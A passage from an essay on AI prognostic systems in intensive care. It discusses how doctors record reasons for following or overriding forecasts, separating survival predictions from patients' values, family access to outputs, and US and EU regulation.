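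A measure of uncertainty can also be right on average but too pessimistic about survivors, as Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues' measure was. A hospital should check any such measure separately for patients who survived and, as far as possible, among patients whose treatment continued.

### Recording reasons for following as well as overriding

Many systems prompt doctors for a reason only when they reject the advice, so agreeing is quicker and only disagreements leave a written record. In their guidance, the American medical boards ask doctors to document only their departures from the advice, which is a milder version of the same imbalance.

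Asking both groups for reasons would remove that advantage. The case for doing so rests partly on two studies, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in which researchers asked for a reason only from doctors who had not offered comfort care or who opted out of a referral. Care shifted towards the options that required no reason, but neither study isolated the effect of asking for one, so the evidence is indirect.

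The most likely failure is that doctors would write "consistent with clinical picture" for every patient. A better form would have doctors name one fact the system did not have and explain how it affected the decision. If there was no such fact, the doctor could say so, and the hospital would learn that the decision was probably based on the forecast.

Doctors may also write less honestly if a lawyer can read the form. Some American hospitals can keep safety reviews out of court, and they could file the explanations with those reviews. But then the family, who have the best claim to know why treatment stopped, could not read them either.

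### Separating facts from values

Another proposal would confine the system to factual questions, such as the chance of survival and the likely disability, and let patients or their surrogates say which outcomes would be acceptable. The doctor would then explain how the forecast and those preferences led to a recommendation. Separating them would reveal disagreements that a single answer hides. In Rubenfeld's survey, many clinicians who saw identical APACHE predictions still chose opposite treatments, so at least part of their disagreement was not about the forecast.

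The Amsterdam model shows why it matters to separate forecasts of recovery from moral judgments, because its weight for age may mix the two. A doctor ought to be able to check the forecast against data and argue about the judgment, but the model gives a single percentage that combines them.

Even factual forecasts contain value judgments, because someone has to choose whether to predict death in hospital, survival to six months or the ability to live independently. Studies of cardiac arrest commonly count severe disability and death together as a "poor outcome", a label that some patients would accept and others would find insulting. Developers can't avoid these choices, but they can limit the damage by reporting death and each level of disability separately.

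### Letting families see the output

If a forecast influences a doctor's recommendation, the family is responding to the system's advice whether they know it or not. Seeing the forecast would let them question it and point out facts about the patient that it left out. They may also have more to learn from it than the doctor does, as the cancer patients in SUPPORT did.

There is little evidence that giving families a numerical prognosis would change their minds, since the decision aid for surrogates hardly affected their estimates of prognosis. Some families would be worse off with a number. Many seriously ill patients do not want to discuss such matters, and a frightened relative may treat a percentage as an instruction.

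American law adds a practical obstacle, because it excludes decision-support software from device regulation only if the software advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. A manufacturer could therefore avoid regulation more easily by not letting families see the software's output. In Europe, the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for uses on a separate list in the Act. A family could have this right after a decision based on an emergency triage system, which is on the list, but not after one based on a medical device that predicts death in intensive care.

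A hospital could still tell families that it uses such a system, offer to show them the forecast, and have a doctor explain how often similar forecasts are wrong. A family who declined to see the forecast would at least know that a computer had contributed to the advice.

### Would a sufficiently accurate adviser settle the matter?

If the system is better than the doctor, all these safeguards can harm patients. Each time a doctor overrides a correct forecast, a patient may lose a chance of recovery or spend weeks dying on a ventilator. This is an argument for having doctors follow a system once it is accurate enough, as they follow a reliable blood test.

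This is a good argument when applied to the forecast itself. A system could reasonably be called "accurate enough" if adding the doctor's estimate no longer improved its predictions for patients of that kind. In SUPPORT, the doctor's estimate did improve them, so neither source deserved complete deference. If a future system met this standard, and its forecasts held up in patients whose treatment continued, a doctor who preferred their own estimate would be harming patients out of pride.

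But survival is only part of the decision. Let p be the chance of survival if treatment continues, V the value the patient places on the life they would then have, and B the burden of the treatment on the same scale. If only the patient's interests count, continuing is worthwhile when

p × V > B, or p > B / V

Suppose two patients each have exactly a 20% chance. One would go through almost anything to see her daughter grow up, and her B / V is 5%. The other dreads dependence and has already had months of treatment, and his B / V is 40%. Treatment should continue for the first patient and stop for the second, even though the system is perfectly accurate about both. Hardly anyone could state such a threshold as a number, and illness may change it, but patients who differ in this way are common.

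Accuracy still matters in this calculation. If the system wrongly gave the first patient a 4% chance, that figure would fall below her threshold and she would lose treatment she wanted. The same error would make no difference for the second patient. The accuracy a decision needs therefore depends on how close the forecast is to the patient's threshold, and a doctor has to ask the patient about that threshold before knowing whether the forecast is good enough.

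Another model might predict the patient's values too. The Swiss predictor was often wrong about resuscitation, but later ones may do much better. Patients who can speak would still be entitled to refuse a treatment, even if a model correctly predicted that they would later be glad of it. If a patient can't speak, a very accurate model's prediction would be strong evidence of what they would have chosen, and their family would need a good reason to ignore it. Someone would still have to decide what to do if the prediction conflicted with what the patient had told a relative the week before, and answer for that decision.
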